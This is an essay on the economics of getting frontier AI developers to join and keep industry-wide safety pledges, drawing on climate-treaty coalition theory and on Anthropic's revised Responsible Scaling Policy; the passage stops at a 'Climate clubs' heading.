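# Self-Enforcing Agreements and How to Induce AI Developers to Join Industry-Wide Safety Pledges

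## Why AI safety pledges face a joining problem

An AI safety pledge is a public promise by several developers to follow stated safety practices, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The most important signatories are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power, and safeguards can take time and money. Each company may therefore prefer that the others bear the burden, a problem that also affects environmental treaties. Economists have studied this problem mostly in agreements between states, but much of their work is relevant to whether companies will join a pledge and stay in it.

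One example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2023 it committed on its own to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its main justification was that competitors might not pause too.

### What Anthropic changed

The commitment first appeared in Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level. It also promised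 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under that first version, Anthropic could almost never use competitors' behaviour as an excuse. A footnote ruled out the argument that a dangerous model was acceptable because other companies' models were dangerous too. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic said it would use the exception only in consultation with governments.

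Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, widened the exception. It still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote now let the company lower its requirements if another developer crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that in that case its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

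Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. It described a "collective action problem" in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one of them might achieve little. If others went ahead, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

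The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix with what remains of the conditional promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about theirs, it will match their level of protection and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

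Writing for GovAI, a research organisation, Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They found that Anthropic previously started from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but future protections, notably security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, moved into the industry-wide recommendations.

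This episode is weaker evidence about demanding promises than it may appear. Anthropic gave up the commitment before its most burdensome provisions applied, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Rivals were only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also cited capability tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though it is no longer obliged to.

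### Why one developer's promise depends on the others

A company might want a safeguard adopted everywhere and still decline to adopt it. Suppose five developers are considering a safeguard, and each adopter would lose 3 units through delay and reduced sales. Each adoption lowers the shared risk of catastrophe by an amount worth 1 unit to every one of the five. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone loses 3 and gains 1, a net loss of 2. If all five adopt it, each loses 3 and gains 5, a net gain of 2. But a developer that stays out while the other four adopt it gains 4 and loses nothing.

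That last developer is free riding because it benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Countries have the same incentive in climate agreements. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* explains that nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of lower emissions, and that cutting emissions is expensive, so a demanding agreement needs "sticks or carrots" to keep its members.

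In the example, a lone adopter pays 3 and produces benefits worth 5 across the group, so a sufficiently public-spirited company would go ahead. Anthropic, however, claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would take over the lead. Economists call a related effect leakage, where business or activity moves to outsiders when others restrain themselves. With enough leakage, even a company that cared only about the public good would have reason to wait until its main competitors had agreed to act. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input.

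Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which each party gains by defecting although all would prefer mutual restraint. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he believes that some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the example, such a company might value each adoption at only half a unit. Universal adoption would then bring it 2.5 units at a cost of 3, so it would refuse to join even if everyone else had signed. A promise of reciprocity would not change its decision, so someone would have to change its costs or benefits.

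Karnofsky named no companies, so outsiders cannot check his claim, and as an Anthropic employee, he has an interest in the conclusion. Williams and Freund, who do not work at Anthropic, accept that the collective action problem is real. The disagreement matters for the design of a pledge because developers that would gladly restrain themselves if others did mainly need assurance that the others will, plus some guard against free riding. A stronger reason to join is needed for those that expect to gain from a race.

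Assurance is hard to obtain. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only with strong evidence about every competitor that has highly capable models, so a single careless or secretive developer is enough to block it. Karnofsky conceded that companies can barely tell what safeguards their rivals have, or how capable their rivals' internal-only models are. On this account, the appendix signals Anthropic's intentions, and robust coordination would need a different mechanism.

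### Joining and complying

The obvious remedy is a joint pledge, in which each developer accepts an obligation because the others accept it too. Such a pledge has to solve two problems, participation and compliance. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, an analysis of why climate agreements had achieved so little, the economist Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty must enforce both. Participation concerns whether a party that could join becomes a signatory or remains an outsider. Compliance concerns whether signatories do what they promised.

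Getting companies to join a pledge and getting them to comply with it require different tools. Inspections and fines can make signatories comply, but they don't apply to a company that never signed. Tougher penalties may even discourage companies from signing. A pledge that every signatory keeps can therefore still fail if the developer whose conduct matters most hasn't joined.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries, had trouble with both participation and compliance. It contained a minimum participation clause, a rule that an agreement binds no one until a stated number or share of parties has joined. Such a clause can reassure a party that fears acting alone. But Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, objected that Kyoto's threshold was so low that the treaty could take effect while limiting less than a third of global emissions.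 For compliance, the treaty in effect relied on countries that missed their targets to punish themselves, which Barrett thought unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

A self-enforcing agreement needs no outside enforcer, because each party expects to be worse off if it leaves. For example, when manufacturers agree on a common charging plug, a company that switched to its own design would lose customers. Safety pledges lack that property by default. A developer that leaves may be able to release its next model sooner and still benefit as the remaining signatories reduce a risk that threatens it too.

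How well a pledge works depends on its breadth and its depth. Breadth is the share of relevant parties that have joined, so a pledge signed by eight of ten frontier developers has a breadth of 80 per cent. Depth is how much the pledge makes its signatories do beyond what they would have done anyway. A promise to halt a profitable training run has great depth, but a promise to publish a safety policy has none for a company that already publishes one and intends to continue.

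Depth is easy to overlook because shallow promises produce excellent compliance records. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed with optimistic research on international regulation that states generally comply with their treaties. But they warned against concluding that enforcement is unnecessary, since states often write treaties that ask for little change. Likewise, when a developer reports having kept every promise in a pledge, one needs to know what it would have done without signing.

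The more an agreement requires of its members, the less attractive joining tends to be. Economists have expressed this tension in formal conditions for when a group of signatories will hold together. The choice of design also involves a trade-off. Stavins and Barrett's *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements* compared proposed climate treaties and found that the approaches offering cheap emission cuts were unlikely to attract much participation or compliance, while those that states would probably carry out were poor value for money.

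An inducement, meaning any reward for joining or penalty for staying out, can ease these tensions. For example, a government might offer signatories faster data-centre permits. An outsider penalty is a loss imposed on a party because it has not joined. A compute provider, which supplies the chips or cloud data centres on which AI models run, could impose one by refusing to serve developers outside a pledge. In the five-developer example, staying out is worth 4 units to the fifth developer and joining is worth 2, so a penalty of more than 2 units would make joining the better choice.

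### Why treaties are the natural comparison

States, like pledging companies, join agreements voluntarily. No world government can make them sign a treaty, and most treaties let members leave. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew after ratifying it. Barrett (2000) pointed out that even states that have joined can choose whether to comply. Anthropic had comparable freedom when it changed its own policy. The change needed approval from its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not consent from any competitor or regulator.

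Research on treaties offers no settled conclusions to apply to AI. Barrett noted in the same article that scholars disagreed about whether free riding was a problem in making international agreements, and about whether compliance was one. Companies also differ from states in ways that could help a pledge. They operate under governments that can regulate them, and they depend on suppliers, customers and insurers, any of which might treat signatories and outsiders differently. Anthropic wrote in the 2026 policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. It also asked countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, which would require persuading sovereign states to cooperate, as treaties do.

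Whether a pledge can overcome its joining problem therefore depends largely on who stands around it. In each case, from the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to the AI slowdown proposals of 2026, the same four questions apply:

1. Who could penalise outsiders? The candidate must control something that outsiders need, such as a market, a licence, chips or insurance.
2. What triggers the penalty? A government might act because a company has refused to sign, because it has failed a safety test, or for reasons unrelated to safety. Only a trigger that joining can switch off gives the company a reason to join.
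3. What does the penalty cost the party imposing it? A cloud company that turns away a large developer gives up revenue, and outsiders will discount a threat that would hurt its maker badly. Barrett (2008) warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.
4. Can outsiders get round it? A refusal by one cloud company means little to a developer that can rent similar chips from a competitor or build its own data centre.

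## Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small or shallow

How severe a penalty on outsiders must be depends partly on how many developers would join a pledge without one. Economists usually study this question with a two-stage game. In its best-known versions, either only a few parties join or many join an agreement that requires little of them.

### The participation game

In the first stage, each party decides whether to join. In the second, the members jointly choose their actions to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, trace the game to work on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. The puzzle was why any firm would join a cartel, since members give up sales to keep the price high, while outside firms benefit from the high price without limiting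 their own sales.

Hoel applied the game to pollution treaties in the early 1990s, as did Carraro and Siniscalco, and Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

A stable coalition has to meet two conditions. Internal stability means that no member would gain by leaving, and external stability means that no outsider would gain by joining. Karp and Simon express both with a function g(n), which measures what a party gains by becoming the nth member instead of staying out. A coalition of n members is stable if

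g(n) ≥ 0 > g(n + 1).

The nth member is then content to stay, and nobody wants to become member n + 1, assuming that indifferent parties join. The value of g depends heavily on how the other members respond, so a party thinking of leaving must consider whether the rest would carry on without it.

### Ten developers and one precaution

Suppose ten identical developers are considering a precaution, such as an extra month of testing before each release. Each developer that takes it loses 3.5 units but lowers a shared risk, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. No developer would take the precaution alone, because its net loss would be 2.5 units. If a coalition of n members takes it, each member gains n units and loses 3.5, so the coalition acts only if it has at least four members.

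With four members, each member nets 0.5 and each of the six outsiders gets 4, for a total of 26. If all ten acted, each would net 6.5, for a total of 65.

Four is nevertheless the stable size. If one of the four left, the remaining three would no longer find the precaution worthwhile and would drop it, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. The four would take the precaution whether or not a fifth developer joined. Joining would raise the fifth developer's benefit from 4 to 5 but cost it 3.5, leaving it with 1.5 instead of 4, so it would stay out, or leave if it had already joined.

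The incentive to leave is the same in every larger group. A developer that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 unit of benefit it got from its own precaution, for a gain of 2.5. If all ten had joined, a developer that left would get 9 instead of 6.5. Keeping all ten in would therefore require a penalty of at least 2.5 for leaving, unless the others could credibly threaten to abandon the precaution if one left. A minimum participation clause is meant to create such a threat.

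Karp and Simon, who analyse a general version of this example, point out that a cheaper precaution can attract fewer members, because the stable size is the cost of the precaution divided by its benefit to each party, rounded up. If better tools cut the cost from 3.5 to 2.9, three developers would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, and a fourth would leave. The total payoff would fall from 26 to 21.3, even though the total from full cooperation would rise from 65 to 71.

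### What leakage adds

Leakage adds a competitive cost to the cost of the precaution itself. Suppose each outsider takes 0.2 units of business from each signatory that acts, perhaps because the outsider's models reach customers sooner. If a group of four acted, each member would now gain 4, pay 3.5 for the precaution and lose 1.2 to the six outsiders, a net loss of 0.7. With five members, each would gain 5, pay 3.5 and lose 1 to the five outsiders, a net gain of 0.5. The stable size therefore rises to five.

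| Members | Signatory's payoff | Its payoff if it leaves | Signatory's payoff with leakage | Its payoff if it leaves, with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

The stable coalition grows only because smaller groups have become useless, and leakage makes a broad agreement harder to sustain. Without leakage, a developer that leaves a group of ten saves 3.5 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2.5. With leakage, it also takes 0.2 from each of the nine remaining members, or 1.8 in total, so the penalty needed to keep all ten rises from 2.5 to 4.3.

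The example also assumes that lost business moves to outsiders without making the world more dangerous. If less careful developers took the lead, as Anthropic feared, each signatory's precaution would be worth less than 1 unit to the others, and more members would have to join before taking precautions made sense.

### Broad but shallow agreements

In the ten-developer example, a company either takes the precaution or does not. When members can choose how much to do, the standard model gives an even smaller coalition. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) sets out a simple version in which each extra unit of effort costs a party more than the last, while the benefit of each unit to everyone else stays constant.

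If the cost and benefit parameters both equal 1, each member of an m-member coalition makes m − 1 units of effort because it takes into account the benefit to the m − 1 others. Each member bears a cost of (m − 1)²/2 and receives (m − 1)² from the others, for a net benefit of (m − 1)²/2. If one member leaves, the remaining m − 1 members each cut back to m − 2 units, and the former member receives (m − 1)(m − 2) without making any effort. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, so m can be at most 3.

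The limit of three members holds however burdensome the effort or severe the harm, because both parameters cancel out. Each member must do more in a larger coalition, and beyond three members, a member saves more by leaving than it loses when the others cut back.

One response is to ask for less. Barrett's 2002 article *Consensus Treaties* concerns agreements that give up depth to gain breadth. Karp and Simon cite it, along with later work by Finus and Maus, as showing that a coalition with modest aims may achieve more than one that tries to take every member's losses fully into account. Harstad captures this with a weight w, between 0 and 1, that each member's contribution gives to the other members' interests. Parties will stay in a coalition of m members if

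m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With full weight the limit is three, as before. With a weight of 2/9, a group of ten holds together. For ten developers, the formulas give the following results:

- In an ambitious coalition of three, each member makes 2 units of effort, and the total payoff to all ten developers is 48.
- In a modest coalition of ten, each member also makes 2 units of effort, and the total payoff is 160.
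- With full cooperation, each developer would make 9 units of effort, and the total payoff would be 405.

The modest agreement does much better than the ambitious one here, though it achieves only about 40 per cent of the available benefit. It is also easier to enforce, since members have less to gain by cheating. If the ten developers in the earlier example agreed on a precaution a tenth as large, a developer that left would gain 0.25 instead of 2.5, and fear of bad publicity might be enough to keep all ten in.

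According to Harstad, a shallow agreement is the better choice when many reluctant parties matter and few would join regardless of its terms. If a few frontier developers create most of the risk, and some of them would accept strict terms, weakening the pledge to attract many smaller companies may lose more safety than it gains.

Actual treaties roughly fit this pattern. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 186 parties to the UN climate convention, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions. Only 38 countries had originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol, though the ceilings were meant only for developed countries. Finus also reported that, according to the few studies of effectiveness, emission cuts under several treaties were close to what self-interested countries would have made anyway.

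### Reasons to doubt the pessimism

Many treaties have far more than three members. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) cites a database of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements, including amendments and protocols, and notes that some have attracted many members and done important work. Economists call this mismatch with the theory the "paradox of international agreements". But membership figures alone don't refute the theory, because it allows for large but shallow coalitions.

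It also allows for large coalitions when cooperation gains little. If the precaution in the ten-developer example cost 9.5, all ten would join, but each would net only 0.5, for a total gain of 5. *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza) credits Barrett (1994) with naming the "paradox of cooperation", the finding that stable coalitions improve welfare very little whether they are small or large. In the paper's own model, large coalitions become possible when cutting emissions is very cheap, but countries would then make nearly the same cuts on their own.

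Karp and Sakamoto reply that the link between small coalitions and large potential gains depends on the equations chosen and is not a general rule. Karp and Simon confirm that when benefits are proportional to total effort, at most three countries join if the cost of each extra unit of effort rises at a constant or increasing rate. But when they drop that restriction on costs, stable coalitions can be any size.

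The ten-developer example can show why if it includes a second, much larger precaution. Each developer that takes it bears a cost of 57 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 6. It is worthwhile only if all ten take it, since nine would gain 54 each at a cost of 57. With both precautions in place, each developer nets 9.5. If one left, the other nine would keep the cheap precaution and drop the expensive one, and the leaver would get only 9, so it would stay. The ten-member coalition is now stable without a penalty, although the four-member coalition is stable too. This result depends on numbers that happen to make the expensive precaution worthwhile only with all ten members, and nobody has shown that the costs of AI safety follow that pattern.

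Other critics object that the two-stage game makes leaving too easy, because a leaver assumes that everyone else will stay. Harstad reviews models in which members foresee that one departure may set off others. In the version with adjustable effort, the stable sizes become 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. In the ten-developer example, a group of eight becomes stable if developers can leave but not rejoin. A member of the eight nets 4.5. If it left, others would follow until four remained, and it would net 4.

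Repetition can support even more cooperation. Suppose the ten developers face the same choice every year, and all ten will abandon the precaution forever if anyone skips it. A defector gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 6.5 a year. Cooperating is then the better choice for any developer that values a payoff next year at more than about 28 per cent of the same payoff this year, an easy condition for most companies to meet.

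The threat is not fully convincing, because carrying it out would require the other nine to drop a precaution that still earned each of them 5.5 a year. They would have good reason to forgive the defector instead. Karp and Sakamoto note that such threats may be implausible. The threat also depends on someone noticing the defection. In Harstad's version, better monitoring lets members promise more, because a cheat is more likely to face consequences.

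Some dynamic models do without such drastic threats. Harstad describes one, developed with Battaglini, in which countries agree on emissions but not on investment in green technology. Countries invest too little when a new round of negotiations is near, because a country that has already invested gets a worse deal, so they prefer long agreements. But if an expected member stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to return. Investment falls in the meantime, which also hurts the absent country and gives it a reason to join. The coalition can then grow well beyond three members. Harstad also reports that the coalition was small again when other researchers changed the timing so that this investment problem disappeared.

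In Karp and Sakamoto's model, a large and lasting agreement can form without sanctions or long-term commitments. Any member can reopen negotiations in any period, and a series of weak, short-lived agreements can precede the lasting one. For this to happen, members must believe that success is possible but difficult. Members who expected another good agreement to follow quickly would abandon the existing one in the hope of being outsiders next time, while members with no hope of a better agreement would settle for a mediocre one. The model also requires patient parties, and Karp and Sakamoto had in mind negotiations that might be "painstakingly long". AI developers that expect the decisive period to last only a few years may not have time for repeated failures.

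### How AI developers differ from countries in a treaty

The small number of frontier developers helps. In the example, the stable coalition is a fixed number of companies (four), not a fixed share of the industry (40 per cent). If only five developers existed and the costs and benefits stayed the same, four would still join, and they would achieve 80 per cent of the gains from full cooperation. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds that labs in a small group are almost certain to deal with each other again, so they have reason to take the threat of exclusion seriously.

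Having few developers helps less if one careless company can cause a catastrophe by itself. In the example, each developer's precaution removes an equal share of the risk. If the risk instead depends mainly on the least careful developer, a pledge signed by four developers out of five may achieve very little.

Developers are also unequal, and economists disagree about how this affects coalitions. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, draws on findings by Barrett and McGinty that differences in costs and benefits could allow larger and more valuable coalitions. Harstad's survey reports that differences in preferences often shrink coalitions, and that very unequal parties may need side payments to form a large one. A leading developer might have to offer a reluctant rival money or technology in exchange for restraint.

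Inequality also matters in a race because a pause by the leader can give the laggard a chance to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. Between these cases, both would pause under some conditions if they trusted each other. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake, much as Karnofsky expects some developers to do.

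#### Private benefits from safety

A developer can benefit from its own safeguards, for example by avoiding a scandal or winning cautious customers, which lowers the net cost of a precaution. In the ten-developer example, a company would act alone if the net cost fell below 1, so a pledge would then have no depth. At a net cost of 2.5, each developer would still need partners, but the stable coalition would shrink to three.

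Benefits that only signatories receive are more useful to a pledge. If members shared research worth more than 2.5 units to each company, and any company that left lost access, all ten would stay. Diamantoudi and colleagues note that linking a public good to such a members-only good is a well-known way to improve cooperation. This is awkward for safety research, though, because withholding a good safeguard from outsiders leaves everyone exposed to their less safe models.

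The most important private benefit may be the company's own survival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when that benefit would be enough to make profit-maximising firms slow down. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, letting capabilities advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

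The result depends on how the disaster risk compares with the profit from speed. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single measure, the effective hazard, and find three ranges:

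- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both racing and pacing can be stable.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing can be stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing straight away. It therefore races, although it would slow down if its rival did too. When the hazard is between the two limits, firms need assurance that their rivals will slow down more than they need a penalty for racing.

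The firms can provide that assurance by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. The threat is more believable than the one in the ten-developer example, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm could build a lasting lead by developing a model internally before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing may therefore fail if detection takes too long. Karnofsky's concession about internal-only models suggests that this delay matters in practice.

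The model's optimistic result depends partly on its assumptions that there are only two firms and that they agree on how dangerous racing is. A company that thought the danger much lower than its rival did might keep racing no matter what assurances it received.

#### Winner-take-most races

In an ordinary environmental treaty, a country that stays out saves some money. An AI developer that stays out may also win a dominant market position, which could be worth far more than the precaution costs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two motives in a model of three labs. Each lab bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates, which is the usual free-rider problem. Arriving earlier also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

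The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the labs had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1 per cent. First removing the contest for the prize, while leaving the free-rider problem in place, closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those probabilities. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

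Those figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. The share attributed to the contest also depends on the assumptions and method. It falls to 69 per cent if racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, and to 44 per cent if one also averages over the order in which the two motives are removed. The direction of the result is more persuasive than its size. In the ten-developer example, leakage raised the penalty needed from 2.5 to 4.3, and a large enough prize could raise it much further.

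A winner-take-most prize can lead companies to race even when they all expect to lose. Kapelko summarises a model by Tan (2025) in which two developers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Suppose that being first costs 1 unit, deployment has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a failure costs each company 10. The leader gets 90 per cent of the prize and the follower 10 per cent. If the prize is worth 2, the leader loses 1.56 on average and the follower loses 1.84. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the system, but each would rather be first than second. With these costs and this risk of failure, the trap disappears if the follower gets at least 40 per cent of the prize.

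Such a prize also undermines the repeated-game argument, which depends on rivals being able to retaliate later. A developer that believes an early lead will become permanent has little reason to fear retaliation from the companies it leaves behind.

It is uncertain whether the prize is that large. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They argue that these payoffs understate the dangers of racing and overstate the rewards, partly because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Their argument mainly concerns states, and a company could still find a temporary lead very profitable even without domination.

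#### Pledges with sanctions for cheating

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which pairs of competitors can promise each other to develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one competitor breaks it, its partner or an outside institution may punish it by slowing it down, though a partner that does this also loses some speed. A competitor that never made a promise faces no punishment for unsafe development. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that, under all the conditions examined, this arrangement produces high levels of the behaviour that is best for society.

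The result suggests that companies might accept punishment for cheating if doing so made their rivals' promises credible. But these agreements are between pairs, so a company that refuses to commit doesn't get the other's promise either. In an industry-wide pledge, a company that refuses can still benefit from the lower risk without sharing the signatories' burden.

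## What penalties on outsiders can change

The signatories themselves might be able to impose the 2.5-unit loss that would keep all ten developers in the pledge. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) models countries that trade with one another and share a public good. In the model, countries supply too little of the public good without a threat of trade sanctions. A credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. Every country then joins, so no country loses any trade.

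In a later article, Barrett pointed out that a sanction that works well never needs to be used. This makes penalties hard to judge from the record, because an unused penalty may be either an effective deterrent or an empty threat.

### A tipping point among ten developers

Suppose there is no leakage and each signatory of an active pledge can impose a loss of 0.6 units on each outsider without losing anything itself, perhaps by refusing to share security tools. Four signatories impose a loss of 2.4 on each outsider, slightly less than the 2.5 a developer saves by staying out, but five impose a loss of 3, which is more than it saves.

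| Developers already in | Next developer's payoff if it joins | Its payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

A coalition of four is still stable, because a fifth developer would lose 0.1 by joining. But once six have joined, each remaining developer gains by joining, and once all ten have joined, none would want to leave. The same penalty can therefore result in a pledge with four members or all ten, depending on how many developers expect the others to join.

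A minimum participation clause can get the group past this gap. Suppose the pledge binds nobody until six developers have signed. Until then, a developer loses nothing by signing, because no signatory has to take the precaution. The sixth developer to sign brings the pledge into force and earns 2.5 instead of zero. Each of the remaining four then does better by signing than by staying out. So no developer can lose by signing, whatever the others do.

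A clause with a threshold of five would also bring the pledge into force, but one of the five members could then gain 0.1 by leaving. A threshold of ten would give every developer a veto. The early signatories also have to respect the clause. Four of them could earn 0.5 each by going ahead without the others, and if the others expected that, the pledge would stop at four members. Treaties have some protection against this because international law specifies when a treaty binds states. Companies would probably need a contract to get the same effect.

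The gap exists because the penalty grows with the number of signatories. But a large cloud company could impose the same loss on an outsider whether four or nine developers had joined. If that loss exceeded 2.5, a fifth developer would join at once, and the pledge would not need a clause to reach ten signatories.

### When signatories would carry out the threat

Signatories usually lose something by penalising outsiders. Suppose the pledge now obliges each signatory to penalise every outsider, and each penalty it imposes reduces its own payoff by 0.2. In a group of six, each member loses 0.8 by penalising four outsiders and is left with 1.7. It could get 2 by leaving, so the agreement would not last. In a group of seven, each member would net 2.9 and would get only 2.4 by leaving, so all seven would stay. The clause would therefore have to require seven signatures.

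The cost of penalising an outsider is a bigger problem if nothing obliges the signatories to act. Once a developer has firmly refused to join, the signatories only lose money by penalising it, and a developer that foresees this will ignore the threat. Each signatory also has reason to leave the penalising to others. Nine signatories together would impose a loss of 5.4 on a lone outsider, more than twice what is needed to make it join, so any one of them could drop out of the boycott without changing the outsider's decision.

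Leakage can make the threat of a penalty believable, though it also raises the penalty needed. If an outsider takes 0.2 units of business from each signatory and the penalty stops this, signatories gain by imposing it as long as it costs each of them less than 0.2 units. Barrett gave this as the main reason the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were credible.

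A total ban on trade can fail in other ways. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from climate change. Depending on those differences, threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases, a credible threat would have held a global agreement together, but the signatories would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments between signatories could make the threat credible in some of those cases. These numerical examples show that embargoes can backfire, but not how often real ones would.

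Penalties can also force a party into an agreement that harms it. If the other nine developers have signed, a developer that values each company's precaution at only 0.2 units gets −1.5 by joining and −3.6 by staying out. It therefore joins, even though it would have been better off if nobody had proposed the pledge. Barrett argued that sanctions are acceptable against free riders but not against every party that declines to take part, and that "sticks" often need to come with compensating payments. Such a developer would also have good reason to lobby against the pledge or retaliate.

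A developer might also sign to escape the penalty and then secretly skip the precaution. Barrett thought a penalty large enough to deter staying out would largely prevent this too, because the worst a signatory can do is behave like an outsider. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, objected that this holds only if the parties can observe each other's conduct perfectly and at no cost. In their model, members pay for an independent body that carries out random audits and fines violators.

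Audit costs can enlarge the coalition, just as a costlier precaution does. For example, if audits cost each signatory 0.8, the stable coalition without outsider penalties grows from four to five, and the total payoff rises from 26 to 28.5. But McEvoy and Stranlund also found that costly enforcement makes some agreements not worth forming. For AI developers, whose internal testing is hard for rivals to see, an outsider penalty without inspections may increase signatures without increasing compliance.

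### Climate clubs

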